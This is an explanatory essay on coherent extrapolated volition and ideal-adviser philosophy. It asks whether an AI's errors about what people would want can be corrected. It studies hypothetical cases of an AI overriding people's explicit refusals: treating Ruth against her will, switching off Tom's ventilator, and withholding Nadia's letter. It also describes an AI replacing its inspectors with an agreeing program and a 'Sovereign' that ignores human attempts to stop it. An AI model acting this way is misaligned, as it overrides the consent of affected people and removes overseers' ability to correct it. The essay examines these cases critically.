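# Whether an AI's mistakes about what people want can be corrected afterwards

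## What it means for an AI to act on what people would want

Some proposals for very capable AI would have it act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, instead of what they say they want now. The question is what happens after such an AI does something to you because it wrongly calculated that you would want it. Perhaps someone notices and undoes the damage. Perhaps nobody can undo it, or the AI should have asked you first, or only you are entitled to call it damage.

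The best-known of these proposals is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI and worked at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what goal engineers should give a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He left out the technical side of building one, although he thought that one part of it, designing a framework for the AI's goal that does not automatically lead to human extinction, was harder than choosing the goal.

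### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. He guesses that it is in A and asks for that box, but the person he asks knows that it is in B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's *decision* is to take box A, but his *volition* is for box B, because he wants A only on the mistaken belief that it holds the diamond. Giving him A would satisfy his request but would not help him.

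Yudkowsky describes the problem in four ways: Fred would have been happier opening box B, he will predictably look back and wish he had chosen it, he wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and he would have picked B if he had known the facts. All four agree about the boxes, so it makes no difference there which one is the test. In other cases they can disagree. Suppose a family moves an old man to another town against his wishes. He may be glad of it five years later, though he might have refused to go even if he had known every relevant fact. An AI built to predict his later satisfaction would count the move as a success, while one built to predict his informed choice would count it as an error. An *extrapolation error* is a gap between the AI's account of what someone would want and the standard set for that account, so the term has no definite meaning until the builders say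 what the standard is.

The example also shows that whether a mistake about Fred's volition can be corrected depends on how the helper acts on it. Yudkowsky lists several things the helper could do: advise Fred to ask for B, open both boxes and let him look, hand him B, destroy box A with a flamethrower, quietly move the diamond into A, or let Fred choose badly and learn from it. Suppose the helper was wrong and the diamond was in A after all. If the helper opened both boxes, Fred sees the diamond and takes it. If the helper gave him B, he finds it empty and swaps it for A. Only destroying box A makes the mistake impossible to correct, because Fred can no longer swap for it.

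### The four conditions

Extrapolating Fred's wish about the boxes means changing one belief. The full definition of CEV changes a good deal more. It covers what humankind would wish for under four idealising conditions, and Yudkowsky gives an illustration or a reason for each:

- *If we knew more.* Fred asks for box A, and would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was.
- *If we thought faster.* Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought they would see, and prefer, a way of doing it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky counts thinking more cleverly under this heading too.
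- *If we were more the people we wished we were.* Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. A look inside his mind shows that he simply hates Steve. It also shows that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to outgrow his own. With the hatred reduced he would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of his volition.
- *If we had grown up farther together.* People form their views in company. A forecast of what someone would become alone in a padded cell leaves out most of what would have shaped them, so the AI has to model how people would influence one another.

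Some of the conditions are easier to check than others. Anyone can open a box to find out what Fred would want if he knew more. No similar check can settle whether the real Fred is the one who hates Steve or the one who disapproves of hatred. Yudkowsky says Fred's own wishes about which parts of himself to count should decide this. That works here because, in the story, Fred has a clear and deepening wish to be rid of his hatred, but many people have no such settled view of their own worst motives.

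Yudkowsky imagined the AI using a detailed model of each person's mind. It would estimate what would happen if that mind gained knowledge or thought for a year, and how its opinions would change over fifty years of growing up. He acknowledged that calling a process a "volition-extrapolating dynamic" guarantees nothing, since someone could give that name to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves.

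The word *coherent* adds the restriction that the AI acts only on extrapolated wishes that agree with one another. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on a reference site about AI alignment, gives two examples. Nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, however much they reflected, so the AI should prevent that. People would still disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should leave those alone. Weighing one person's wishes against everyone else's is a separate problem.

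### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky introduced three quantities to describe how an extrapolation of what people would want can become unreliable. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them, but they are still useful for sorting cases.

*Spread* is unpredictability. There may be a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody knows or can compute. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. Better forecasting can reduce some kinds of spread but not muddle, since the AI may already foresee that you will be annoyed either way.

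*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. The person's actual decision has a distance of zero, and Yudkowsky distinguishes three levels above that.

When what a person would want is only a short distance from what they asked for, they would readily agree to it once someone explained. In Arbital's example, a friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade, so you bring the lemonade and your friend sees why.

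At medium distance, a person would need long education and argument to reach the conclusion, but would then find it obvious. Someone set on revenge against a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to societies over time. Yudkowsky puts Fred's plan to kill Steve in this category.

At long distance, the present person finds the wish incomprehensible rather than outrageous. Everyday life has only rough parallels, such as a toddler whose parents pay into a pension for her. Yudkowsky's example is a far-future version of ourselves that values cheesecake enormously, for no reason we could follow.

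A person's present wishes can be close to what they would want on one question and far from it on another. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. Fred would need years of study before he could say what a safe AI's code should look like, and different possible Freds would write different code. But he does not want anyone to build an AI that fills the solar system with paperclips, even if he doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

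Of the three quantities, distance affects correction most directly. At short distance, the AI can tell the person what it proposes and see whether they agree. At medium distance, the person must first be educated to check the proposal, and that education may change them. At long distance, the person can't check at all, because they couldn't make sense of either a correct extrapolation or a badly broken one, and so couldn't tell them apart.

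Yudkowsky drew a practical rule from this for humans. They should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at it and too fond of running each other's lives. If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision. Yudkowsky did not extend the rule to a superintelligence. He thought that giving Fred a genie that would explain why his wish was dangerous, but grant it anyway if Fred told it to be quiet, was hardly better than shooting Fred. This argument has some force when the wish is fatal and the danger is a matter of fact. It is much weaker when Fred understands the facts and objects to the AI's view of his better self.

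### A starting procedure, not a plan for society

Yudkowsky meant CEV as an *initial dynamic*, the first procedure for extrapolating people's wishes that the programmers set running, rather than a permanent system of government. Its main job is to find out what people would want to replace it with. That might be a better method of extrapolation, a legislature, a constitution, or no AI at all, in which case the system would shut itself down. The programmers therefore don't have to get everything right, as long as the procedure is good enough to find its own faults and its own successor.

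He distinguished this from a "Nice Place to Live", his term for an attractive picture of life under such an AI. In his version, background rules few enough for people to learn would govern the world without managing the details of individual lives. He wanted such features left out of the initial dynamic because they were guesses, added complexity, and would be harder to remove than to add. He expected people's extrapolated wishes to call for emergency first aid to civilisation and leave the rest of the work to humanity.

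Replacing the procedure corrects the method, so the new version may judge later people better, but it doesn't undo what the first version did to people it misjudged. As Yudkowsky accepted ("One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum"), the first version also has to be sound enough to recognise that it needs replacing.

Yudkowsky called parts of his essay on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) obsolete on publication. After two days, he realized he had been confusing the initial dynamic, the procedure the AI would start with, with the Nice Place to Live. He had proposed rules under which the AI's influence would depend on how strongly people's extrapolated wishes agreed. He now feared that those rules would force compromises over how to replace the initial dynamic, so he moved them to the Nice Place to Live and would restore them only if they did not interfere. His remark revised one part of the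 proposal, though it has since circulated as a disavowal of the whole. He did add that he might scrap CEV altogether in 2005.

### Later restatements

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to *Time to Think about ASI Constitutions*, which surveys earlier attempts to say how a superintelligence should behave. The Arbital article restates the idea with three conditions instead of the original essay's four. People would know everything the AI knew; they could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments; and they would know themselves perfectly, with better self-control or a better ability to change themselves. The article omits the condition that people had grown up farther together, and it replaces the wish to be a better person with self-knowledge. It concedes that self-control raises a further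 question about which parts of a person ought to control which.

Arbital is also much more definite about when anyone should try this. It describes CEV as the ideal target for an autonomous superintelligence, but only for builders who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated goal. A project should attempt it with its second AI at the earliest. The first should be a "Task AGI", an artificial general intelligence that performs a relatively simple task rather than pursuing an open-ended mission. This is because an AI pursuing CEV would act on its own indefinitely, the goal refers to itself, and even a phrase like "know more" involves many value judgements. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky doubted that human beings at their present level of intelligence should attempt CEV at all, even with a long time to deliberate.

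MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's June 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, contrasts two designs. One is an AI that is disposed to accept correction although it does not want exactly what people want. The other is a "CEV-style Sovereign", which wants exactly what people would want on reflection and is therefore safe to run "without it accepting any human input trying to stop it". Ignoring a human objection does no harm if the AI has extrapolated those wants correctly, but if it has not, nobody outside the machine can halt it, and any correction has to come from the system that made the error. Yudkowsky considered the Sovereign far out of reach for a first attempt, and thought the correctable design looked unworkable too, though somewhat less so.

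The latest restatement of CEV is MIRI's *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online resources for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which MIRI announced in September 2025 (*“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!*, 2025). It presents CEV as "our own stab" at the question in its title. The AI would look for points on which people would converge and, where they would not, for shared principles to fall back on. It would extrapolate the wishes of all living humans, which MIRI considers the easiest starting point for people who disagree to accept. MIRI regards the topic as a distraction for now, since nobody can yet put any particular goal into an AI. On that view, every case of an extrapolation going wrong, including the ones that follow, is still a thought experiment.

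The term is now used more loosely. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a wiki entry last edited in April 2026, notes that people often use "CEV" for what an idealised version of one person would want. Habryka (2026) uses it that way in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, which asks what Putin would do with the world if he were wiser and didn't need to hold on to power. In the 2004 usage, only humankind has a CEV, while one person has an extrapolated volition. The older usage is clearer, because a person who says the AI got them wrong is disputing its account of their own extrapolated volition, regardless of what everyone else would have agreed on.

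### Three positions on a mistake

One position is that the error may be permanent, because some acts make it impossible to return to a state as good as the one before. Another is that consent is the safeguard, so the AI must get permission from the *affected person*, the one whose life, body, mind or circumstances the decision changes, and may not rely instead on its own prediction that they would approve. The last is that only the affected person, not the AI or any onlooker, has the standing to judge whether the result was a mistake.

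## The ways an extrapolation can be wrong

To act on what someone would want, an AI has to know the relevant facts about the world and have an accurate model of the person. It then needs a procedure for working out what that person would want under better conditions, and it has to carry out the answer. Any one of these steps can go wrong while the others go right. (If the builders never managed to give the AI the goal of following people's extrapolated wishes, that is a separate and probably worse problem.)

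Ruth, a hypothetical professional violinist, is quick to anger and quick to laugh. A single treatment would make her permanently calmer. Her doctors have explained it, and she has refused. An AI that can treat her anyway concludes that she would want the treatment if she knew more and thought longer, so it treats her.

### Four errors in one case

The AI may have its *facts about the world* wrong. Suppose it believes that the treatment affects only temper, when it also removes most of a patient's pleasure in music. Ruth would have refused it if she had known. This is Fred's mistake about the diamond, except that the AI has the false belief.

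The AI may also know all about the treatment but have a wrong *model of the person*. It has seen Ruth apologise after her outbursts and cancel two hospital appointments, and it concludes that she dislikes her temper but is afraid of hospitals. But she may have apologised because she was rude and cancelled because she was busy, and she may think her temper is what makes her stand up to bullies. To infer what someone wants from what she does, an observer has to assume something about how well her actions serve her wants, and different assumptions lead to different conclusions from the same records. Recording more of Ruth's behaviour won't necessarily help, but asking her might, unless the AI treats her answer as further evidence that she is afraid.

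The AI can also fail in *execution*. Suppose it correctly works out that Ruth would want to try a low dose that wears off after a month, but she gets the permanent treatment because of a fault in its instructions to the clinic. Or suppose she would want someone to raise the subject again after a hard winter, and the AI takes her willingness to hear about it as permission to proceed.

The *idealising procedure* is harder to define. Even with perfect facts, a perfect model of Ruth and faithful execution, the AI needs a rule for changing that model. This rule determines how much to teach the simulated Ruth, whether to let her feel what calm is like, and which of her traits to strengthen. The simulated Ruth accepts the treatment if the AI strengthens her wish to be patient with her children, but refuses it if the AI strengthens her dislike of taking drugs to change one's character.

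Deferring to the person's own wishes, as Yudkowsky did with Fred's hatred, doesn't help here because Ruth hasn't made up her mind about her temper. Yudkowsky noted that uncertainty about what kind of person to be may affect hundreds or millions of other decisions. He also suspected that people who routinely modified their own minds would see predictable regret after such a change as similar to Fred's regret on learning where the diamond was. But in Ruth's case that comparison assumes the point in dispute. Fred wants diamonds just as much after he learns which box to open, whereas the treatment may change what Ruth wants. If she is glad of it later, the treatment may have produced that gladness.

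### Ideal advisers

Philosophers worked on versions of this procedure for more than a century before CEV, as a way to define what is good for a person. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong co-written by the pseudonymous crazy88, traces the idea to Henry Sidgwick. In 1874 Sidgwick considered defining a man's future good as what he would now desire if he could accurately foresee the consequences of every action open to him.

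The post illustrates a flaw in the simple version with a trip to the cinema. Someone who wants to see a film should look up the session times, but a fully informed version of them already knows the times and has no desire to look them up. An AI that copied the informed person's desires onto the uninformed one would therefore leave them without the times they need.

Peter Railton's 1986 definition avoids this problem by making the informed self an adviser. On his view, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information, and without errors in thinking or in choosing means to his ends. Rosati (1995) named such views "Ideal Advisor" accounts and counted John Rawls and Richard Brandt among their advocates. In Brandt's version, a person's rational desires are those that survive "cognitive psychotherapy", his term for repeatedly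 and vividly bringing the relevant facts to mind.

Brandt and Railton could disagree about Ruth. If her aversion to the treatment survives every repetition of the facts, Brandt's process lets her refusal stand. Railton's adviser, looking at her from outside, might still wish that she would lose the aversion. So two sets of builders could each faithfully follow a respectable philosophical account, yet only one of their machines would treat her.

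What an informed Ruth would want for the actual Ruth is also different from what an informed Ruth would do. Sobel attacked the whole approach in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), but in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service he defended it against the complaint that the informed agent may be weak-willed and choose badly. He argued that this doesn't matter, because the account is meant to explain what makes the uninformed person's life go better or worse, and it doesn't need an agent who chooses her own good perfectly. So it isn't enough for an AI to simulate the informed Ruth and copy her behaviour, since the copy may include her lapses.

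Loeb (1995) identified two intuitions that make these theories attractive. The first is that a person's good must have something to do with what motivates her or could motivate her. The second, which he called the epistemic intuition, is that the motivations we would have with full information are better than the ones we have in ignorance. These intuitions conflict in Ruth's case. Every fact or experience the AI gives the adviser improves her information, but it may also make her less like the actual Ruth, who has to live with the advice.

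The builders can choose from many procedures. *On the limits of idealized values* defines the general view as the claim that something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if, and because, that person would have certain attitudes towards it after some idealisation. Its examples of idealisation include having full access to information, vividly imagining the facts, removing biases, and reaching the end point of a negotiation or vote among representatives of different perspectives. Each of these would be a different program, and the builders have to choose one to start with before Ruth's wishes about the procedure can influence it.

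### Whether one mind can judge every life

Ruth's adviser has to compare her life with the temper to her life without it. Sobel's second and third objections, as crazy88 summarises them, assume that some lives can be evaluated only by someone who has lived them, and that living one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias. An adviser who had spent forty years as calm Ruth would find the first week with the temper unbearable, for reasons that have little to do with how the actual Ruth experiences it.

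The most plausible remedy Sobel found was amnesia. The adviser lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. He thought this failed in two ways. An adviser who remembers every life at once judges each from a perspective she had in none of them, and may judge badly. The process might also drive her insane. Requiring the adviser to be sane may not help, because anyone who could stay sane through it might be too unlike Ruth to speak for her.

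In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky questioned the first premise. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him heroin. So having lived a life doesn't automatically make someone's verdict on it right. He would have the AI model how a person would judge future experiences by their *current* values, including how much they now care about satisfying desires they will acquire later.

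This seems the best reply available, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to treat Ruth, because her contentment after the treatment would be the same kind of evidence as the addict's enthusiasm. Yudkowsky admitted that his reply also replaces one difficulty with another, since builders would have to specify how a person should care about a future self without simply adopting that self's desires. And the more weight the AI gives Ruth's current values, the less it can overrule her. If those values always take priority, it can do little more than correct her factual mistakes.

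Rosati doubted that the adviser was a possible person. In his review of her paper, Norlin (1995) explains the argument by contrasting two choices. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easy to picture, because your tastes will be the same whichever you eat. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is different, because you have to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either. An adviser who fully appreciated both would be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

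Norlin thought Rosati had shown that imagining this adviser leads to vexing problems, but not that the adviser couldn't exist. He also suggested that Rosati might be able to accept the account if "full information" meant everything the person is *capable* of knowing, rather than everything there is to know about her options. This change keeps the adviser recognisable, but it limits what she can know. If Ruth can't imagine what it is like to be calm, neither can her adviser, and that feeling may be most of what the treatment offers.

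### The adviser as a stranger

Even if such an adviser were possible, Ruth might have no reason to listen to her. Rosati held that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Norlin gives the example of someone who freely tells her friends their faults. To understand the discomfort this causes, her adviser must empathise with the friends. But if the person herself has no empathy, the adviser's wishes may not matter to her, just as a chocolate-hater may not care that an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to order black bottom pie.

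Norlin called it an empirical question whether real people would care what their advisers wanted for them. Some of this is easy to test by presenting the adviser's case to Ruth and seeing whether it persuades her. The test works only when the extrapolation is short enough for her to follow the case.

Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), had a deeper version of the worry, which is that the limitations that full-information accounts idealise away "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Part of what Ruth values in an evening with friends may depend on her having few free evenings and not knowing how this one will go. An adviser with unlimited time and perfect foresight could know that Ruth values such evenings but be unable to value them in the same way.

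Beaulieu's reply, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, starts from another of Rosati's complaints, that these accounts identify a person with her current motivations even though she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu counts the ideals among the motivations. If Ruth has always admired calm people and tried to become one, then a calm adviser is the person she was aiming to be, but if only her sister admires calm people, the adviser is a stranger with Ruth's memories. The reply helps least when a person's ideals are themselves unsettled.

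Sobel's fourth objection is that the adviser may look down on the person she advises. Having known a far better existence, she might see the actual life as we might see our own after severe brain damage, and decide that her counterpart would be better off dead. Yudkowsky attributed this to the known tendency of people to feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as a gain of the same size. Suppose Ruth's present life rates 60 and the calm one 80. The difference is a gain of 20 when seen from her present life, but a loss that feels like 40 or 50 when seen from the calm one. Yudkowsky proposed that the procedure rate the outcomes themselves, which it must do anyway to get consistent preferences, and give the adviser an accurate model of how the original person would experience each one.

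That would remove this distortion, although it leaves open whether the calm life should get an 80. Another commenter on the post argued that an adviser in that position would recommend raising the person to the adviser's own level and would have no reason to recommend death. This eases the worry about death, but Ruth has refused to be raised to the adviser's level.

### When the order of the arguments decides

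Sobel's first objection, "too many voices", is that people's outlooks change, so a person has a different ideal adviser at each moment of her life. crazy88 notes that choosing the adviser from one moment seems arbitrary, while combining all the advisers requires a way to weigh their preferences against each other. The same problem can arise at a single moment if the adviser's conclusion depends on the order in which she hears the arguments.

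Suppose the simulated Ruth starts out undecided, at 50 on a scale from 0 (certain refusal) to 100 (certain acceptance). The AI has two arguments to give her.

- *Argument A:* a bad temper is a condition, like short sight, and people who have lost theirs say they don't miss it.
- *Argument B:* people who have had the treatment are bound to approve of it, because it changed the part of them that would have objected, so their approval is no evidence.

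Either argument moves her 30 points if she hears it first. If she hears A first, she goes to 80 and begins to think of her temper as a disorder. B then sounds to her like an excuse produced by the disorder, so it moves her back only 10 points. She settles at 70 and accepts. If she hears B first, she drops to 20 and stops trusting reports from people who have had the treatment. A depends on those reports, so it moves her up only 10. She settles at 30 and refuses.

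Both Ruths have heard the same arguments and made no logical mistakes. If each argument had a fixed weight, both would finish at 50. The order matters because accepting one argument changes how she assesses the next. An AI that ran the simulation once would report a definite answer and have no sign that the other order would give the opposite one.

Defenders of CEV in forum discussions have suggested that she could correct for this if she knew about it. They argue that order effects are themselves facts, and that most people dislike the thought that their values depend on such an accident, so an informed person would keep reflecting until she reached a stable view. That may often happen, but it needn't, because each version of Ruth has a reason, by her own standards, to stay where she is. If the Ruth at 70 learns that the other order would have left her at 30, she can answer that the other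 Ruth fell for an excuse, and the Ruth at 30 can answer that she is the one who saw through the testimonials.

The *parliamentary model*, inspired by Bostrom, gives both a vote. The AI simulates many versions of the person, from different starting times and along different paths, and they vote and trade. By trading, the two camps of Ruths might agree on a month of the low dose, which neither had proposed. crazy88 argues that the model escapes three of Sobel's objections, since it gives the many versions a way to reach a decision and needs no amnesia. The fourth objection, about contempt for ordinary lives, may still apply.

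The outcome then depends on how the members are chosen. If 60 of 100 members heard A first, treatment wins a simple vote, and if 60 heard B first, refusal wins. crazy88 points out that if most of the possible lives would drive a person insane, choosing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad". A commenter asked why anyone should accept a parliament within one person when nobody accepts one as the final answer between people. The post's defence is that ideal-adviser theories try to define what is good for someone, whereas an AI only needs a reasonably accurate way of finding it out. By that standard a parliament seems better than a single run, if only because the AI could tell from a split vote that the answer is in doubt.

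The forum argument over order dependence then turned to whether anyone could safely launch CEV. One supporter proposed that the AI act only on wishes that every extrapolated human shares. He expected these to include the survival of humanity, whatever the order of the arguments, and thought that if he was wrong, the AI would at worst do nothing. He assumed that people who say they want humanity gone are lying or joking. His critics answered that an intuition about who is joking is a poor basis for an irreversible launch. They also argued that if the method of extracting shared wishes is faulty, the AI could use its superhuman ability to pursue a target that is worse by everybody's standards, rather than do nothing.

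In a later exchange, defenders conceded that extrapolation may have many possible answers but denied that all of them are equally good. One said he would be content with a procedure picked at random from a range of honest ones, such as having a thousand copies of one thoughtful person deliberate until a large supermajority agreed on a plan. Another guessed that extrapolation stays stable as people become moderately wiser but has no single end point as their wisdom grows without limit, so an AI should extrapolate only moderately far.

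The critics have the stronger argument about launching, because the reassurance that the AI will do nothing depends on the method whose reliability is in question. The random draw is a reasonable answer to a different worry, that CEV is worthless without a unique answer, since any of several good futures would be far better for humankind than extinction. But the draw doesn't help Ruth, because one result could leave her as she is and another could change her permanently.

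### Which errors would show

A false belief about the world usually has consequences that someone notices. If the treatment takes away Ruth's pleasure in music, she may complain, and if she doesn't, other patients' records will still show the same loss. But this treatment also makes people placid, so Ruth might give up the violin without complaining. The absence of a complaint is weak evidence that nothing went wrong whenever the act itself has made the person less likely to complain.

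A complaint doesn't prove that the AI made an error either, because in a case of muddle a person will object whatever the AI does. Whether Ruth's word should settle the matter is a question of authority, separate from what anyone could detect.

Execution errors can be visible even if Ruth never objects. If the AI keeps an honest record of its conclusion, an inspector can compare it with what happened and see that the record lists a low dose for a month but Ruth got the permanent treatment.

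The builders would want to test an AI's model of a person by checking its predictions, but the person's own forecasts are an imperfect standard to check them against. *Preference Discovery*, an economics paper, reports research in which people seem fairly good at predicting how much they will enjoy familiar and immediate things. They are worse at predicting changes in their own tastes, and they make systematic errors in forecasting their happiness. So if Ruth refuses because she expects to be miserable when calm, the AI has some reason to doubt her expectation, but if she refuses because she doesn't want to be that sort of person, this research gives no reason to discount what she says, because she isn't forecasting her happiness.

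A useful test of a language model would have it predict what particular people will think after they have learned more and had time to consider, and then compare its predictions with what they later say. A high overall score could still mean very little if few people change their minds. Suppose that 100 people refuse a treatment and that, after a year of further information, 90 still refuse and 10 have changed their minds. A model that predicts no change for anyone is right 90 per cent of the time but misses all 10 people who changed, and those are the cases that matter. A better model might pick out 20 people as likely to change, including 8 of the 10 who do, although its overall accuracy would be lower, at 86 per cent. The other 12 people it picked out would still refuse, so an AI that treated everyone on the list would be acting against the considered view of most of them.

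The people in such a test would have to remain untreated during the year, or the test would measure the effect of the treatment on their opinions. Even a perfect result would cover only a year of reflection, and nobody can interview Ruth as she would be after fifty years of thought, having become more the person she wished to be.

An error in the idealising procedure is the hardest kind to see. Suppose the AI always gives the simulated Ruth argument A before argument B. She accepts treatment, the AI treats the real Ruth, and the real Ruth says she is glad, just as the AI predicted. An inspector finds that every step in the record followed the specification. Rerunning the extrapolation with B first would show that the answer depends on the order of the arguments, but not which answer is right. Agreement among several different procedures would be more reassuring, provided they didn't share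 the same fault.

Some philosophers would say that a correctly run procedure can't be wrong about Ruth. *Against Utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post about Sobel's paper, quotes a passage according to which typical idealisers think the ideal response *constitutes* the fact about what a person has reason to do, rather than *tracking* an independent fact. On that view, once the builders have chosen the right procedure, the only possible errors are in its inputs and its operation. If the procedure is instead a way of finding out what is good for Ruth, as crazy88 proposes for CEV, it can be wrong, and the builders need other evidence about her good to check it against. It would be inconsistent for them to excuse the procedure's imperfections by calling it an estimate, but treat it as a definition when Ruth says that it got her wrong.

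In practice, people test a procedure by looking at its results. A participant in the forum exchange asked the supporter of unanimous wishes how he would respond if a brain scan showed that, deep down, he wanted all life destroyed. Most people would conclude that the scanner was faulty. The participant's allies argued that builders who choose among procedures by whether they like the results have already decided what the results should be, so the extrapolation adds nothing.

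One compromise is to choose a procedure by its results in easy cases and trust it in hard ones. crazy88 gives the easy case of a man who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. Any acceptable procedure should find that he wants water, and that Fred wants the box with the diamond in it. But in both cases, learning a single fact changes the person's mind but not their values. Even thousands of correct results in cases like these would give the procedure's builders no evidence about how it handles Ruth, who knows the facts and refuses.

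## What makes a mistake impossible to undo

If no test shows in advance that the AI is right about what Ruth wants, its builders may plan to fix its mistakes as they find them. Whether this works depends on what fixing a mistake requires.

An act is *irreversible* if no action available afterwards leads to a state as good, by the relevant standard, as the one before it. The definition needs a standard because nothing can be undone in the strictest sense, while almost anything can be undone in a loose sense by paying for it. Suppose the helper burned box A with a flamethrower, and Fred's diamond was in it after all. If Fred wanted a diamond to sell, another of the same size from a jeweller fully makes up for the loss. If the diamond was his grandmother's, no replacement will. Whether the loss can be reversed depends on what Fred values, so an AI that misunderstands his values may also misjudge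 whether it can reverse what it did.

It also matters who can reverse the mistake. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) studies AI agents that change files, databases and public information, and sets three requirements for restoring the earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full. The agent must already be able to restore it without another person's help. No outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it. A message telling a man's employer about his illness fails the last requirement, because the employer still knows after the AI deletes the message.

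Restoring the old state can also do damage. In some of their tests, an agent changed a text file and another writer then added to it. Restoring the saved copy recovered the original text exactly but erased the later work. A procedure that merged the versions kept both when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but left the conflict unresolved where they overlapped. Ruth's case would be like the overlapping edits. If she lives calmly for five years and a machine then restores her brain to its state before the treatment, she gets her temper back and loses five years of memories. Merging the two versions of Ruth would be hard because the calm has affected nearly everything she did in between.

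### Four ways to lose the way back

Tom is unconscious and on a ventilator. The AI that runs his ward concludes that he would not want to live paralysed, and switches the ventilator off. The next day his sister brings in a letter from him saying he would want to live in any condition. Everyone now knows the AI was wrong, but Tom has died and the mistake cannot be undone. His death is an example of the *loss of something irreplaceable*. The burning of a manuscript or the extinction of a species is also an example, if people valued that particular thing and not just something of its kind.

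A mistake can be impossible to undo because it causes the *loss of an opportunity*, even if it takes away nothing the person already had. Suppose Nadia's AI sorts her letters and withholds one that her estranged brother sent, because it has concluded that she would be happier without him. He is dying and wrote to make peace, and he dies a month later. Mistakes like this are hard to notice because Nadia has no reason to miss a letter she never knew about. The AI could have corrected its mistake by giving her the letter on any day that month, but her brother's death made the mistake permanent without any further action by the AI.

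A mistake can also persist because it changes the person who would have complained, as Ruth's treatment did. Suppose the treatment weren't permanent and a pill could bring her temper back within a week, but the calm Ruth doesn't ask for it and her family enjoys the quiet. Whether her approval makes the treatment right is a separate question, but a mistake like this can last a lifetime even when it would be easy to undo.

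Finally, an error can cause the *loss of the means of correction*. For example, the AI might close the only factory that makes the pill because no patient ever asks for it, or replace the inspectors who read its records with a program that always agrees with it. Nobody is worse off that day, but from then on every other mistake is permanent too. Yudkowsky considered this danger when discussing an AI that follows each individual's extrapolated volition separately, instead of the wishes on which humankind agrees. He thought that people could later move from the collective procedure to the individual one, but not back, because separately extrapolated individuals cannot rewrite the rules that govern how they affect each other. Any mistake the programmers made in those rules would last forever. He called the individual design "a one-way hatch" and concluded that an initial dynamic should not start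 with one-way steps already taken.

His argument is a good reason to prefer the collective procedure if the two are otherwise about equally good. It is weaker if the collective procedure would do people more harm before they replaced it.

### Putting things back and paying for them

Restoration gives the person back what they lost, while compensation gives them something else. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) use this difference to classify what AI agents do. Reading a file changes nothing, so there is nothing to undo. Creating a file can be exactly reversed by deleting it. Booking a ticket can't be exactly reversed, but the agent can cancel for a fee and leave things in an acceptable state, so Zhai, Li and Wang call it compensable. They count an act as irreversible if no compensation exists or if it would cost too much.

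They then prove that once an agent has done something compensable that conflicts with the user's revised instructions, no better planning can avoid the burden of putting it right. The proof is a few lines long because the result follows almost directly from the definitions. It is still a useful answer to anyone who expects a sufficiently clever AI to clean up after itself, since even that AI couldn't unsend an email.

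The classification lets the user decide which state is acceptable. This works for tickets, but it gets harder when a system turns the answer into a score, as *POLAR* (2026) does for the tool calls of AI agents. An act with an exact inverse keeps its full weight. An act that the agent can only compensate for loses weight in proportion to the shortfall, so if the full weight is 1 and the compensation falls short by 20 per cent, the act scores 0.8. Acts that use something up for good, or that have effects outside the system, score 0. Applied to people, such a scale would rate a well-compensated injury as mostly undone. Nadia might accept money for the month she could have spent with her brother, and she might be right to, but the money would not give her back that time with him.

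Waghmare and Sufi distinguish acts whose earlier state the agent can restore from acts it can compensate for, which leave a limited difference the user has accepted. They add that an act that can be compensated for may still cause serious harm before the compensation arrives. In Tom's case, the hospital can compensate his sister for her own loss, but the person who was wronged can't receive any compensation.

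### Catching the error and reversing it

To see how much correction improves an AI's prospects, suppose an AI does something because it believes a person would want it. The act is worth +10 to the person if the AI is right, which has probability 0.9, and −200 if it is wrong. Doing nothing is worth 0. These numbers are invented, but an AI that is usually right about people could plausibly produce frequent small gains and rare large losses.

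Suppose an AI's act has a 90% chance of giving a person a benefit of 10 and a 10% chance of being an error that causes a loss of 200. If the act is permanent, its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, so the AI should not act. If someone catches and reverses every error, and each error then causes a loss of only 5, the expected value is 9 − 0.5 = 8.5, so the AI should act. If people correct only half the errors, the average loss per error is 102.5 and the expected value is −1.25. When people correct a share *c* of the errors, the expected value is −11 + 19.5*c*, which is zero when *c* is about 0.56.

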